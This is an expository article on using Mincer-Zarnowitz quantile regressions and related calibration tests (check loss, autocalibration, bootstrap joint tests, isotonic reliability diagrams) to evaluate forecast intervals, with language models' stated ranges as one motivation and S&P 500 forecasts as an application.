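# Mincer-Zarnowitz quantile regressions as a test of language models' uncertainty intervals

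## What it means for an uncertainty interval to be calibrated

An uncertainty interval is a range for an unknown number, together with the probability that the range contains it. A central bank may put next year's inflation between 1% and 4% with 90% confidence, and a quiz player may put the length of the Danube between 2,500 and 3,100 kilometres with the same confidence. Intervals are calibrated if the stated probabilities agree with what happens. Statisticians define that agreement in several ways, and a forecaster who meets one definition may fail a stricter one. Mincer-Zarnowitz quantile regression, a method from economics, tests one of the stricter definitions. It fits a line relating outcomes to the stated bounds, and for a good forecaster the line has intercept 0 and slope 1. Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed the original version, for forecasts of averages, in 1969. Economists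 use the quantile version on forecasts of inflation and of financial losses. It can also test the intervals that language models give, with some complications.

A large language model writes text one fragment (a "token") at a time, and when asked for a number with a 90% range, it writes the range the same way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the confidence a model states in words from the probabilities it assigns internally to each token, and from behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated by one of these signals and badly calibrated by another. Users see the text but not the internal probabilities, and they adjust their trust to how confident the text sounds, so the stated range matters more to them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public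 reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though they offer this as an illustration, not a full survey. Their paper is mostly about confidence that an answer is correct. Ranges for numbers need other definitions, which the forecasting literature supplies.

### Quantiles and the check loss

A quantile forecast is a value that the outcome should fall below with a given probability, called the level and written τ. If a shop's 90% quantile forecast for tomorrow's sales is 120, sales should stay below 120 on nine out of ten such days. An equal-tailed 90% interval is a pair of quantile forecasts, with the 5% quantile as its lower bound and the 95% quantile as its upper bound.

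A 90% interval whose bounds are read as the 5% and 95% quantiles must do more than contain the truth 90% of the time, because each bound also has to be right. *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts* (Allen, Burnello and Ziegel, 2025) points out that the hit rate ignores which side the misses fall on. If outcomes land above the interval 10% of the time and never below it, the hit rate is perfect but both bounds are wrong.

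Forecasters score a single quantile forecast with the check loss, also known as tick or pinball loss. Let y be the outcome, q the stated value and u = y − q the error. Then

ρ_τ(u) = u(τ − 1{u<0}),

where 1{u<0} equals 1 if the outcome fell below the stated value and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, an outcome 10 units above the stated value costs 9, and an outcome 10 units below it costs 1.

Under this lopsided penalty, stating the true quantile minimizes the expected loss. For an outcome that is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 100, the true 90% quantile is 90, and the expected loss from stating q is (0.9(100 − q)² + 0.1q²)/200. This is 4.5 at q = 90, 5 at either 80 or 100, and 12.5 at the midpoint, 50. The same result holds for any continuous outcome. Raising q slightly adds 1 − τ per unit to the loss when the outcome lies below q and subtracts τ per unit when it lies above. The expected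 loss therefore changes by P(Y ≤ q) − τ per unit, which is negative when q is too low and positive when q is too high.

The interval score combines the check losses of an interval's two bounds. For an interval at confidence 1 − α, it is the sum of the two losses multiplied by 2/α. This equals the width of the interval plus a penalty of 2/α for each unit by which the outcome lies outside it. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence the penalty is 20 per unit, so a range from 40 to 60 scores 20 if the truth is inside it and 80 if the truth is 63.

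### Average coverage and autocalibration

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated intervals. For a single quantile, the equivalent is the share of outcomes that fall below it. Both are averages over all cases, so they can be right even when every stated value is wrong.

Suppose a model forecasts sales for two equally common kinds of shop. Sales are uniformly distributed from 0 to 100 at small shops and from 0 to 1,000 at large ones, so the correct 90% quantiles are 90 and 900. The model instead gives 82 for every small shop and 980 for every large one. Sales exceed these values at 18% of small shops and 2% of large ones. The overall rate is therefore 10%, as it should be for a 90% quantile, even though both values are wrong.

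This cancellation doesn't help a user, who uses the forecasts one at a time. If the small shop stocks 82 units, expecting to run out one day in ten, it runs out nearly one day in five, while the large shop pays for 80 more units than it needs. In a less artificial example from Allen and colleagues, many conformal methods, which widen intervals by an amount learned from earlier errors, reach the right average coverage with intervals of one fixed length, even though some cases are harder to predict than others.

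Autocalibration rules this out. A stated τ-quantile X is autocalibrated if it equals the true τ-quantile of the outcome Y among all cases with that stated value, or X = q_τ(Y | X). The model in the example fails because the true 90% quantile is 90 among the shops for which its stated 90% quantile was 82.

*Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (Fosten, Gutknecht and Pohle, 2023), which applies the regression idea jointly at several quantile levels, gives four reasons for wanting forecasts to be autocalibrated. First, users should take autocalibrated forecasts as they are, since no correction based on the stated value would improve them. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) limits this advice to users with no other relevant information about the outcome. Second, autocalibration involves only forecasts and outcomes. Third, it is often more reasonable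 to demand than perfect use of all available information, which few forecasters achieve. Fourth, a forecast's expected loss depends on only two things under the forecaster's influence, departures from autocalibration and the amount of information in the forecast.

### From average coverage to full optimality

Fosten and colleagues trace the term autocalibration to Tsyplakov and to Gneiting and Ranjan, who used it for forecasts that give a whole probability distribution. In *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), Gneiting and Ranjan treated the forecast and the outcome as random quantities with a joint distribution, a setting they call a prediction space. This lets one study the distribution of the outcome given the forecast. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, used this framework to order the notions of calibration by strength, and Resin,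 Yang and Gneiting (2026) refined the ordering in *Hierarchies of Calibration*. For quantiles and intervals, the order from weakest to strongest is as follows.

| Notion | Requirement | Error still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage | Over all cases, a share τ of outcomes falls below the stated τ-quantiles | Opposite errors at different stated values |
| Each quantile given its own value | The share is τ among cases with the same stated τ-quantile | Opposite errors in cases that agree on this quantile but not on others |
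| Each quantile given all stated quantiles | The share is τ among cases with the same full set of stated quantiles | A wrong distribution between the stated levels |
| Whole distribution given itself | Among cases with the same stated distribution, outcomes follow that distribution | Failure to use information the forecaster had |
| Optimality given everything the forecaster knew | The stated distribution is the true one given all of the forecaster's information | Ignorance of things the forecaster had no access to |

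Each requirement implies the ones above it in the table, because a share that is right in every small group is also right across the groups combined. A requirement does not imply the ones below it.

A quantile can be calibrated given its own value but not given the whole set of stated quantiles. Suppose a model's 5% quantile is 0 in two equally common situations, and its 95% quantile is 10 in the first and 20 in the second. If outcomes fall below 0 in 2% of the first cases and 8% of the second, the lower bound is calibrated given its own value, because outcomes fall below it in 5% of all the cases where it is 0. It is not calibrated given both bounds, because the rate differs from 5% in each situation.

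A forecaster can state every quantile, get each one right given its own value, and still have the distribution wrong. Gneiting and Resin construct a forecaster who issues one of two distributions with equal probability, where the two are identical up to a certain point and differ beyond it. Up to that point they have the same quantiles, so opposite errors there can cancel, as they did at the lower bound of 0.

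The usual check for whole distributions is cruder. It tests whether outcomes spread evenly over the stated percentiles, with a tenth of them in each tenth. An even spread guarantees the right coverage for intervals at every level, but only on average over all cases. Gneiting and Ranjan conjectured that a forecast could pass this check, and also match the overall distribution of outcomes on average, without being autocalibrated. Gneiting and Resin proved this with an example in which a forecaster chooses among only three distributions.

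"Auto-calibration" has different meanings in different papers. Gneiting and Resin reserve it for a whole predictive distribution that is calibrated conditional on itself. Allen and colleagues call an interval auto-calibrated when each bound is correct conditional on both bounds. Fosten and colleagues apply the term to a single quantile conditional on its own value, which is the sense that matters for Mincer-Zarnowitz regressions.

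An examiner usually cannot test whether a forecast is fully optimal. Tsyplakov (2015), in *Theoretical Guidelines for a Partially Informed Forecast Examiner*, observes that the examiner seldom has the same information as the forecaster, and wants a test that exposes bad forecasts whatever their origin. For example, nobody outside Sweden's central bank knows everything its staff considered before they issued an inflation forecast. An outsider can test the forecast only against the information it contains and whatever was public at the time. An examiner of a language model has much the same problem, since nobody can list everything the model learned from its training text.

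The middle of the ladder is difficult for another reason. Resin and colleagues judge that autocalibration of a whole distribution is very hard, perhaps impossible, to check when outcomes are real numbers. Allen and colleagues explain that if every stated interval is different, each comes with only one outcome, which is not enough to determine a quantile. An examiner therefore has to assume something about how neighbouring forecasts relate. Allen and colleagues assume that higher bounds go with higher outcomes, and they want at least 500 cases. Mincer-Zarnowitz regression assumes a straight line. Conditioning on a single stated quantile keeps the problem manageable because there is only one number to condition on, and the result can be plotted. *Model diagnostics and forecast evaluation for quantiles* (Gneiting, Wolffram and colleagues, 2023) reviews these plots, called quantile reliability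 diagrams, which show the true quantile against the stated one. An autocalibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The shop model has two points, (82, 90) and (980, 900), and both lie off it.

### Miscalibration, information and the expected loss

An autocalibrated forecast can be useless. Suppose a second model's stated value is always 800, whatever the size of the shop. No small shop sells that much and 20% of the large ones sell more, so sales exceed the stated value in 10% of all cases. Every case has the same stated value, so this 10% rate makes the forecast autocalibrated. But the rate is 0% for small shops and 20% for large ones, which is further from the correct 10% than the miscalibrated model's rates of 18% and 2%.

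What the constant forecast lacks is information, and the expected loss registers the lack. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, shows that the expected loss of any type of forecast splits into three terms, provided that the loss function suits the forecast, as the check loss suits a quantile. The formula generalises one that Murphy published in 1973 for the probabilities of yes-or-no events, and meteorologists have long used it:

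expected loss = uncertainty − information + miscalibration.

For a stated quantile X, with q_τ(Y) for the overall quantile of the outcome and q_τ(Y | X) for the true quantile given the stated value, the terms are

- uncertainty = E[ρ_τ(Y − q_τ(Y))]
- information = E[ρ_τ(Y − q_τ(Y))] − E[ρ_τ(Y − q_τ(Y | X))]
- miscalibration = E[ρ_τ(Y − X)] − E[ρ_τ(Y − q_τ(Y | X))].

Uncertainty is the loss from always stating the overall quantile, and the forecaster can't influence it. Information, which Pohle calls resolution and Gneiting and Resin call discrimination, is how much someone who knows X and uses it perfectly can reduce that loss. Miscalibration is the extra loss from taking X at face value instead. Neither information nor miscalibration can be negative, and miscalibration is zero exactly when X is autocalibrated.

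In the shop example, the model that always states 800 has an expected loss of 62.5, all of it uncertainty. The model that states 82 and 980 has an expected loss of 26.51, which is 62.5 − 37.75 + 1.76. Correcting its two values to 90 and 900 would remove the 1.76 due to miscalibration and leave a loss of 24.75. The miscalibrated model is therefore much better than the constant one. A user with a record of its past errors could also correct most of its miscalibration, but could not improve the constant forecast in this way.

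Gneiting and Resin divide miscalibration further, into a part that can be removed by shifting every forecast by the same constant and a part that cannot. When average coverage is right, no constant shift helps, so the whole 1.76 belongs to the second part. Counting exceedances over all the shops will not detect it.

Allen and colleagues showed the same thing for 90% intervals in a simulation. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew a mean μ from a standard normal distribution and then drew an outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. Several artificial forecasters stated intervals for the outcome.

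| Forecaster | Basis of the interval | Coverage | Average length | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Knows μ and uses it correctly | 88% | 3.29 | 4.23 |
| Unfocused | Mixes the correct distribution with one shifted up or down by 1 at random | 89% | 3.68 | 4.56 |
| Unconditional | States the same overall interval every time | 91% | 4.65 | 5.92 |
| Mean-biased | Uses μ shifted up or down by 1 at random | 73% | 3.29 | 6.55 |
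| Sign-biased | Uses −μ in place of μ | 56% | 3.29 | 14.55 |

Coverage is enough to identify the mean-biased and sign-biased forecasters. It does not separate the ideal, unconditional and unfocused forecasters, since with 1,000 cases chance alone moves coverage by a percentage point or two. Yet only the first two of these are autocalibrated, and the gap of 1.69 between their scores comes from a difference in the information they use.

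How much information a forecast holds depends somewhat on the measure used. Pohle, working with forecasts of the mean, finds that a sign-reversed forecaster has as much information as a fully informed one, because a user who noticed the pattern could flip the sign back. Allen and colleagues assign no information to their own sign-reversed forecaster, because their estimate allows only for outcomes that rise with the forecast. The difference should seldom matter for forecasts of reasonable quality.

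Allen and colleagues also applied eight methods of producing 90% intervals to three standard real-world datasets, on school achievement in Tennessee, bicycle rentals in Washington and comments on Facebook posts. All eight had roughly the right average coverage on all three. On the school data, however, most had more miscalibration than information, which means that they scored worse than a single fixed interval would have. These estimates are rough, because the school dataset has only 433 test cases, fewer than the 500 that Allen and colleagues recommend. They also found some miscalibration for every method on every dataset, but their estimate cannot fall below zero, and in the simulation it was slightly above zero even for the ideal forecaster. A formal test is therefore needed to decide whether a departure from autocalibration is larger than chance would produce.

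## How the joint test works

Mincer-Zarnowitz regression assumes a straight line, so the examiner has only an intercept and a slope to estimate at each quantile level. Every case helps to estimate them, even if no stated value occurs twice.

### Forecasts of averages

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, plotted each outcome against its forecast and fitted a line by least squares:

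outcome = α + β × forecast + residual.

Perfect forecasts lie on the line with intercept 0 and slope 1. If the fitted line matches this line, shifting or rescaling the forecasts would not make them more accurate. The slope is 1 only when the errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts. If high forecasts are too high and low ones are too low, the slope is below 1, even if the errors average zero.

With u for the outcome minus the forecast, the mean squared error splits into three parts:

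E[u²] = (E[u])² + (1 − β)² Var(forecast) + residual variance.

Adding a constant to every forecast can remove the squared average error, and changing the slope can remove the middle term. The residual variance remains after any linear correction.

Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted the line to nine sets of annual forecasts of American output, consumption, investment and industrial production, each covering ten or eleven years from 1953. Eight of the nine slopes lay between 0.91 and 0.97, and the slope for investment in plant and equipment was 0.61. They rejected the joint hypothesis of intercept 0 and slope 1 in most cases, largely because the forecasters had underestimated output and consumption.

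### One quantile

Quantile regression chooses α and β to minimise the average check loss, and its line estimates the τ-quantile of the outcome at each stated value. A least-squares line would run below the diagonal even if every 90% quantile forecast were right, because nine outcomes in ten should lie below such a forecast.

The model in the earlier example stated 82 for small shops and 980 for large ones, when the true 90% quantiles were 90 and 900. With only two stated values, the regression line passes through both points, so its slope is (900 − 90)/(980 − 82), or 0.90, and its intercept is 16. A slope below 1 means the stated values are too far apart, which the overall count of exceedances could not show.

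*Evaluating Value-at-Risk models via Quantile Regression* (Gaglianone, Lima and colleagues, 2009) turned this regression into a test of banks' risk forecasts. A bank's value-at-risk is a low quantile of its returns. At the 1% level, it is a loss that the bank should exceed on one day in a hundred. Most earlier tests used only whether each day's loss exceeded the forecast. With a correct 1% forecast, that happens on two or three of a year's 250 trading days, which is very little evidence, and these tests treat a loss just short of the forecast the same as a quiet day. The regression also uses the distance between each return and its forecast.

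Their statistic is

T · θ̂′ V̂⁻¹ θ̂, with θ̂ = (α̂, β̂ − 1),

where T is the number of days and V̂ estimates the covariance matrix of √T·θ̂. This is a Wald test, meaning that it measures how far the estimates lie from their hypothesised values relative to their own sampling error. If the forecasts are correct, the statistic has approximately a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and it exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time. A regulator can run the test with nothing but the reported forecasts and the returns.

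### Many levels and horizons

A forecaster who states three quantiles at each of four horizons (distances into the future) gives the examiner twelve regressions. If all the forecasts were good and the tests were independent, twelve separate tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 46% of the time. Fosten and colleagues test all the regressions at once. For each level τ and horizon h they fit

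y_t = α_h(τ) + β_h(τ) · X_{τ,t,h} + ε_{t,h}(τ),

where y_t is the outcome in period t and X_{τ,t,h} is the τ-quantile that the forecaster stated for it h periods earlier. Under the null hypothesis every α is 0 and every β is 1.

Subtracting these values from the estimates leaves κ deviations m̂_s, two for each regression. With P cases, the test statistic is

Û = Σ_s (√P · m̂_s)².

Sampling error in the coefficients shrinks roughly as 1/√P, and the factor √P offsets this. Û therefore stays about the same size in larger samples when the null is true and grows in proportion to P when it is false. A regression on 200 cases with an intercept of 0.3 and a slope of 0.8 contributes 200 × (0.09 + 0.04) = 26 to Û.

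Whether 26 is large depends on how noisy the coefficients are and how they are correlated. A Wald test requires an explicit estimate of their covariance matrix. Three quantile levels and twelve horizons give 72 coefficients, so the matrix has 2,628 distinct entries, and someone testing monthly forecasts may have only a few hundred cases to estimate them from. The entries also depend on how densely outcomes cluster near each quantile, which is hard to estimate in the tails. Laura Coroneo (2023), discussing *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* at a European Central Bank conference, agreed that a Wald test can be infeasible with so many conditions.

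Fosten and colleagues leave the matrix out of the statistic and find the critical value by resampling the data, with a method called the moving block bootstrap:

1. Pick random starting points and copy blocks of l consecutive periods until they make up a new sample of P periods. Keep each outcome together with all the forecasts of it.
2. Refit every regression on the new sample to get new deviations m̂ᵇ_s.
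3. Compute Ûᵇ = Σ_s (√P · (m̂ᵇ_s − m̂_s))².
4. Repeat this many times (1,000, for example). For a test at the 5% level, the critical value is the 95th percentile of the values of Ûᵇ.

Subtracting m̂_s in the third step is called recentring. The new samples come from the real data, so their coefficients scatter around the original estimates, and the examiner needs to measure that scatter. Without recentring, bad forecasts would raise the critical value along with the statistic, and the test would rarely reject them.

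Resampling in blocks preserves the dependence between neighbouring periods. Four-month-ahead forecasts made in March and April miss much of the same news, so their errors are similar. Resampling single months would lose this dependence and usually make the coefficients look more precise than they are.

Each resample must use the same blocks for every level and horizon, because errors are also correlated across levels and horizons. Coroneo asked why the test for a single series did not resample all levels and horizons jointly, as the version for several series does. The paper's description is ambiguous on this point, but its proof uses the same blocks for any two levels and horizons, which is necessary to reproduce the covariance between coefficients.

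### The assumptions

Fosten and colleagues prove that, as the sample grows, the probability that the test rejects a true null hypothesis approaches the intended level. The proof requires that no coefficient estimate is, in large samples, an exact combination of the others. It also relies on the seven numbered assumptions listed below, where R is the number of earlier periods used to estimate a forecasting model.

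| | Requirement | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | The joint distribution of outcomes does not change over time, and outcomes far apart in time are nearly independent | Averages settle down as the record grows, and resampled blocks resemble the original data |
| A2 | The same holds for the forecasts, which are continuous and not too prone to extreme values | No handful of extreme forecasts dominates the fit; continuity only simplifies the proof |
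| A3 | The true coefficients lie inside a bounded range | The estimates converge to them |
| A4 | Given the forecast, the outcome has a continuous density that is bounded away from zero and infinity over its range | The sampling error of a fitted quantile stays finite and well behaved |
| A5 | The forecasts vary, and misses from the best-fitting line have the right average rate and no correlation with the forecasts | The data determine both intercept and slope, and the estimates are approximately normal |
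| A6 | Forecasts from an estimated model change smoothly with its parameters, whose errors shrink as 1/√R | Errors in the parameters have a limited effect on the forecasts |
| A7 | P, R and the block length all grow, but the block length becomes small relative to P, and P small relative to R | There are many long blocks, and the examiner can ignore errors in the model's parameters |

The last two matter less for an outside forecaster whose method is unknown, such as a participant in a survey of economists, because the examiner takes those forecasts as given and has no estimated parameters to allow for. Stationarity, the unchanging distribution in A1 and A2, still matters, and it can fail if the forecaster or the questions change.

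The density assumption excludes outcomes that pile up on particular values, such as daily rainfall, which is often exactly zero. In the journal version, Fosten and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the density is positive everywhere. The requirement that forecasts vary excludes some autocalibrated forecasters, such as the model that stated 800 for every shop. With only one stated value, infinitely many lines fit equally well, so the regression has no unique slope. When the stated values barely vary, both coefficients are very noisy.

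### More variables and more series

The augmented test adds variables Z that were known when the forecaster made the forecast:

y_t = α_h(τ) + β_h(τ) · X_{τ,t,h} + γ_h(τ)′ Z_{t−h} + ε_{t,h}(τ).

The null hypothesis now also requires every γ to be 0. Suppose an inflation forecaster passes the basic test but fails when the examiner adds the oil price to the regression. Someone who knew only the forecasts could have taken them at face value, but the oil price held information that the forecaster had not used.

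Examiners have to choose Z in advance, which is difficult when there are many candidates. Fosten and colleagues suggest methods that shrink or summarise a large set of variables, but leave them for later research. Coroneo asked how the bootstrap treats the added variables, which the paper does not explain. Presumably each Z should stay with its own outcome and forecasts when a block is copied, because otherwise the resampled coefficients would lose their relation to one another.

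A multivariate version covers several outcome series, such as inflation and employment. It fits a separate regression for each series, level and horizon and adds up all the squared deviations. Each block takes the same periods from every series, which preserves the dependence between them. Four series at three levels and twelve horizons give 288 coefficients, and a Wald test would require estimating more than 41,000 variances and covariances.

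### The effect of units

The statistic adds squared intercepts to squared slope deviations. An intercept has the units of the outcome and a slope has none, so the result depends on the units. For example, the regression on 200 cases has an intercept of 0.3 percentage points and a slope of 0.8. The squared intercept is 0.09 if the outcome is measured in percentage points and 0.000009 if it is measured as a fraction, while the squared deviation of the slope from 1 is 0.04 in both cases.

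| Unit of the outcome | Intercept | Intercept's contribution | Slope's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 0.003 | 0.0018 | 8 |
| Percentage point | 0.3 | 18 | 8 |
| Basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) | 30 | 180,000 | 8 |

Changing the units affects the bootstrap statistics in the same way as the test statistic, so the false alarm rate stays about right. But it does change the test's power. In basis points it is practically a test of the intercept alone, and in fractions it is practically a test of the slope. In the multivariate version, the series with the largest numbers can outweigh the others. An examiner can divide outcomes and forecasts by a scale fixed in advance, such as the standard deviation of past outcomes, but the choice of scale also determines how much weight the test gives each coefficient.

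Moving the zero point can also change the intercept. If the examiner adds a constant k to all outcomes and forecasts, as in converting Celsius to kelvin, the intercept becomes α + k(1 − β). This is still 0 for a good forecaster, but for a forecaster with the wrong slope it can take any value, depending on k.

After a rejection, Fosten and colleagues split Û into the contributions of each level and horizon to see where the forecasts failed. A large contribution may reflect only noise, since coefficients at extreme quantiles usually have larger sampling errors. Coroneo wanted p-values for the individual levels and horizons in the macroeconomic application, where the paper reported only contributions.

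The fitted line can also be used to correct each stated value X by replacing it with α̂ + β̂X. Fosten and colleagues mention this several times but do not try it, and Coroneo suggested checking how well the corrected forecasts perform. That check would need new cases, because testing the correction on the data used to fit the line would overstate its performance.

### Size and power in simulations

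Fosten and colleagues checked the test on artificial data, where they knew whether the null hypothesis was true. A test's size is how often it rejects a true null, ideally 5% here, and its power is how often it rejects a false one.

The first set of simulations imitates monthly economic data. The outcome follows y_t = 0.6y_{t−1} + ε_t, with normal shocks and an overall variance of 1. A simulated forecaster states the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles one to four periods ahead, using the right formula with a coefficient of either 0.6 or 0.8. The forecasts are autocalibrated when the coefficient is 0.6, but when it is 0.8 the forecaster expects the series to return to its average more slowly than it does.

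The augmented test's power is measured on outcomes that also depend on a second variable. The forecaster ignores this variable but makes the best use of the first, so the forecasts are autocalibrated but not optimal.

The last set imitates daily financial returns, in which volatile days cluster together. The forecaster predicts the 1%, 2.5% and 5% quantiles one day ahead. In the power experiment shown here, it reacts too strongly to the latest return.

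Each row below gives results for three sample sizes. Each figure is estimated from 1,999 simulated samples, so a true 5% rejection rate could appear as anything from about 4% to 6%.

| Test and sample sizes | Block length | Size (%) | Power (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic; 120, 240, 480 | 4 | 3.7, 5.1, 5.5 | 79.2, 97.0, 100 |
| | 8 | 5.3, 3.8, 3.4 | 74.7, 95.9, 100 |
| | 12 | 3.9, 4.4, 4.5 | 74.0, 96.1, 100 |
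| Augmented; 120, 240, 480 | 4 | 5.3, 5.8, 5.2 | 66.7, 97.9, 100 |
| | 8 | 3.4, 5.5, 5.8 | 64.6, 98.3, 100 |
| | 12 | 3.9, 3.8, 5.2 | 63.8, 97.6, 100 |
| Basic, daily returns; 1,000, 3,000, 5,000 | 10 | 2.9, 2.8, 2.7 | 79.2, 98.8, 99.9 |
| | 20 | 2.6, 2.9, 3.4 | 79.7, 98.8, 99.9 |
| | 30 | 3.0, 3.8, 4.5 | 80.2, 99.3, 99.9 |

Apart from sampling noise, false alarms occur no more often than they should, and less often on daily data. Block length makes little difference. Fosten and colleagues recommend a length of about 4 for hundreds of monthly observations and about 10 for thousands of daily ones.

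The power figures look good partly because the forecasts are so bad. In the monthly design, the true slope for a forecaster who uses 0.8 is (0.6/0.8)^h, which is 0.75 one period ahead and 0.32 four periods ahead. The test still fails to detect this error in a fifth to a quarter of samples of 120. Power against a smaller error, such as a slope of 0.9 at every horizon, would presumably be much lower.

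In another experiment with daily returns, the forecaster places every quantile too high by 1, which is about one standard deviation of the returns. Returns then fall below the stated 1% quantile on roughly 80 days in 1,000 instead of 10. Counting those days would almost always reveal the error, but the joint test failed to detect it in 9% to 13% of samples of 1,000 days. It detected the error in every larger sample.

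The likely reason is that nearly all the stated values are well below zero. The intercept is the height of the line at zero, far from most of the data, so quite different pairs of intercept and slope fit almost equally well. A Wald test, unlike a plain sum of squares, allows for the resulting correlation between the two estimates. An examiner should therefore report simple coverage alongside the joint test.

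Coroneo pointed out that the monthly simulations used only one true coefficient (0.6), always ran twelve regressions, and had no sample smaller than 120 cases. The October 2023 version of the paper, four months after the discussion, has the same limits. Coroneo also asked whether the test's power depends only on the gap between the true coefficient and the forecaster's. It probably does not, because the one-step slope is the true coefficient divided by the forecaster's. If the forecaster's coefficient is 0.2 too high, the slope is 0.75 when the true coefficient is 0.6, but 0.33 when it is 0.1. Forecasts also vary less in the second case, which makes the slope harder to estimate.

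### What the test can miss

The true coefficients in each regression are the a and b that minimise E[ρ_τ(Y − a − bX)]. This expected loss is convex, so it is smallest where its derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero:

P(Y ≤ a + bX) = τ  and  E[X · (1{Y ≤ a + bX} − τ)] = 0.

Now set a = 0 and b = 1, and let c(x) = P(Y ≤ x | X = x) − τ be the coverage error among cases with stated value x. The conditions become

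E[c(X)] = 0  and  E[X · c(X)] = 0.

The coefficients are therefore 0 and 1 exactly when outcomes fall below the stated values at the right average rate and the coverage errors are uncorrelated with the stated values. Autocalibration is stricter because it requires c(x) to be zero at every stated value.

Engle and Manganelli's older test of value-at-risk relies on the same two conditions when its explanatory variable is the forecast itself. These conditions don't by themselves imply autocalibration, so Gaglianone and colleagues assume that the true quantile is a linear function of the stated one. Under that assumption, an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 imply that the stated quantile equals the true one.

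If the relation is curved, the coverage errors can cancel. Suppose a forecaster states a 90% quantile of −1, 0 or 1, each equally often, with coverage errors of +d, −2d and +d. The errors average (d − 2d + d)/3 = 0. Multiplied by their stated values, they become −d, 0 and +d, which also average zero. The figures below are for d = 5 percentage points, with outcomes spread evenly over a range of width 4 in each case.

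| Stated 90% quantile | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outcomes below it | 95% | 80% | 95% |
| True 90% quantile | −1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

When this forecaster states 0, the outcome is higher twice as often as it should be. But the regression's true intercept is 0 and its true slope is 1, so even with a million cases, the test would have no more than its usual 5% chance of rejecting.

With only two stated values, as in the shop example, both conditions can hold only if both errors are zero. Each further stated value adds an error that the two conditions do not determine. Testing more levels doesn't help, because each level's regression has the same weakness. Adding the squared stated value to Z exposes the errors in this example, because it adds a third condition, E[X² · c(X)] = 0, and the average here is 2d/3 rather than zero. More complicated patterns of error could still pass.

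Mincer and Zarnowitz knew that a curved scatter of points meant the average error varied with the forecast value. They fitted a straight line because such curves are hard to see in small samples.

### Isotonic reliability diagrams

A quantile reliability diagram, which plots true against stated quantiles, can show curvature. Gneiting and Resin estimate the curve by assuming only that the true quantile never falls as the stated value rises (isotonicity), so the curve need not be a straight line.

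The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm sorts the cases by stated value and starts with each outcome as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the next one, the algorithm merges the two groups and replaces both estimates with the τ-quantile of the merged outcomes. It repeats this until no estimate is higher than the next. Suppose the stated medians are 10, 20, 30 and 40 and the outcomes are 12, 25, 18 and 45. Because 25 is higher than 18, the algorithm merges the middle two cases and gives both the lower median of the pair, 18. The estimates are then 12, 18, 18 and 45.

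No other non-decreasing estimates have a lower total check loss on the same data, and the examiner does not have to choose bins. For the forecaster with three stated values, a large sample would put the points near (−1, −1.2), (0, 0.4) and (1, 0.8), all off the diagonal. If the true curve falls over some range, the diagram tends to be flat there, which is a sign of miscalibration.

This flexibility requires more data. At the 90% level, the estimate for any group of fewer than ten cases is the group's highest outcome, so one unusually high outcome can move a whole stretch of the curve. Gneiting and Resin add bands that show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve might stray from the diagonal by chance. For a single stated quantile, they construct these bands by reshuffling the forecast errors among the cases, a method they call "crude yet viable". It assumes that the errors are independent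 of the stated values. If larger stated values come with larger errors, the bands will tend to be too wide at the low end and too narrow at the high end.

Gneiting and Resin drew such a diagram for the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. One quarter ahead, the curve for the 75% quantile deviated only slightly from the diagonal, and miscalibration generally increased at longer horizons. Pohle had earlier estimated curves for the Bank's forecasts without requiring them to rise. Some of those curves fell in places at the two longest horizons, which made the forecasts look more informative than at shorter horizons. Gneiting and Resin attribute this odd result to overfitting, which the isotonic constraint helps to prevent.

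## The test on stock-market and macroeconomic forecasts

Fosten and colleagues tried the joint test on two sets of forecasts that they produced with standard models. One set covers daily returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and the other covers monthly growth in American prices, output and employment.

### Forecasts of stock returns

The stock-market forecasts come from GARCH(1,1), the classic model of changing volatility. It makes tomorrow's variance depend on today's return r and today's variance:

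σ²_{t+1} = ω + a·r_t² + b·σ²_t.

A large gain or loss raises the forecast variance, which then drifts back towards its average. Tomorrow's 1% quantile is roughly the average return minus a fixed multiple of tomorrow's volatility σ. The quantiles for later days have no simple formula unless the shocks are normal. Fosten and colleagues therefore simulated many possible paths, drawing the shocks from the model's past errors, and took the quantiles of the simulated returns.

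The forecasts cover the 1%, 2.5% and 5% quantiles of the return on each of the next ten trading days. Risk managers mostly use the 1% and 5% quantiles. Several quantiles together also give some information about expected shortfall, the average return in the worst 1% or 5% of cases. Nobody can evaluate forecasts of expected shortfall on their own, but expected shortfall is an average of tail quantiles, so an examiner can check the forecasts of those quantiles instead.

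The returns run from January 2000 to June 2022. The estimation sample started at 3,000 days and grew by one day at a time, leaving P = 2,625 observations for each of the thirty regressions. With blocks of 10 days and 1,000 resamples, the October 2023 version of the paper reports a statistic of 9,834, a 5% critical value of 6,570 and a p-value of 0.01. Blocks of 5 and 20 days gave p-values of 0.011 and 0.015.

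The journal version has different numbers for the same exercise, with a statistic of 8,932, a critical value of 7,072 and a p-value of 0.022. Fosten and colleagues don't explain the change. The forecasts depend on simulated paths, so rerunning the simulation would change them somewhat. The test rejects autocalibration at the 5% significance level in both versions.

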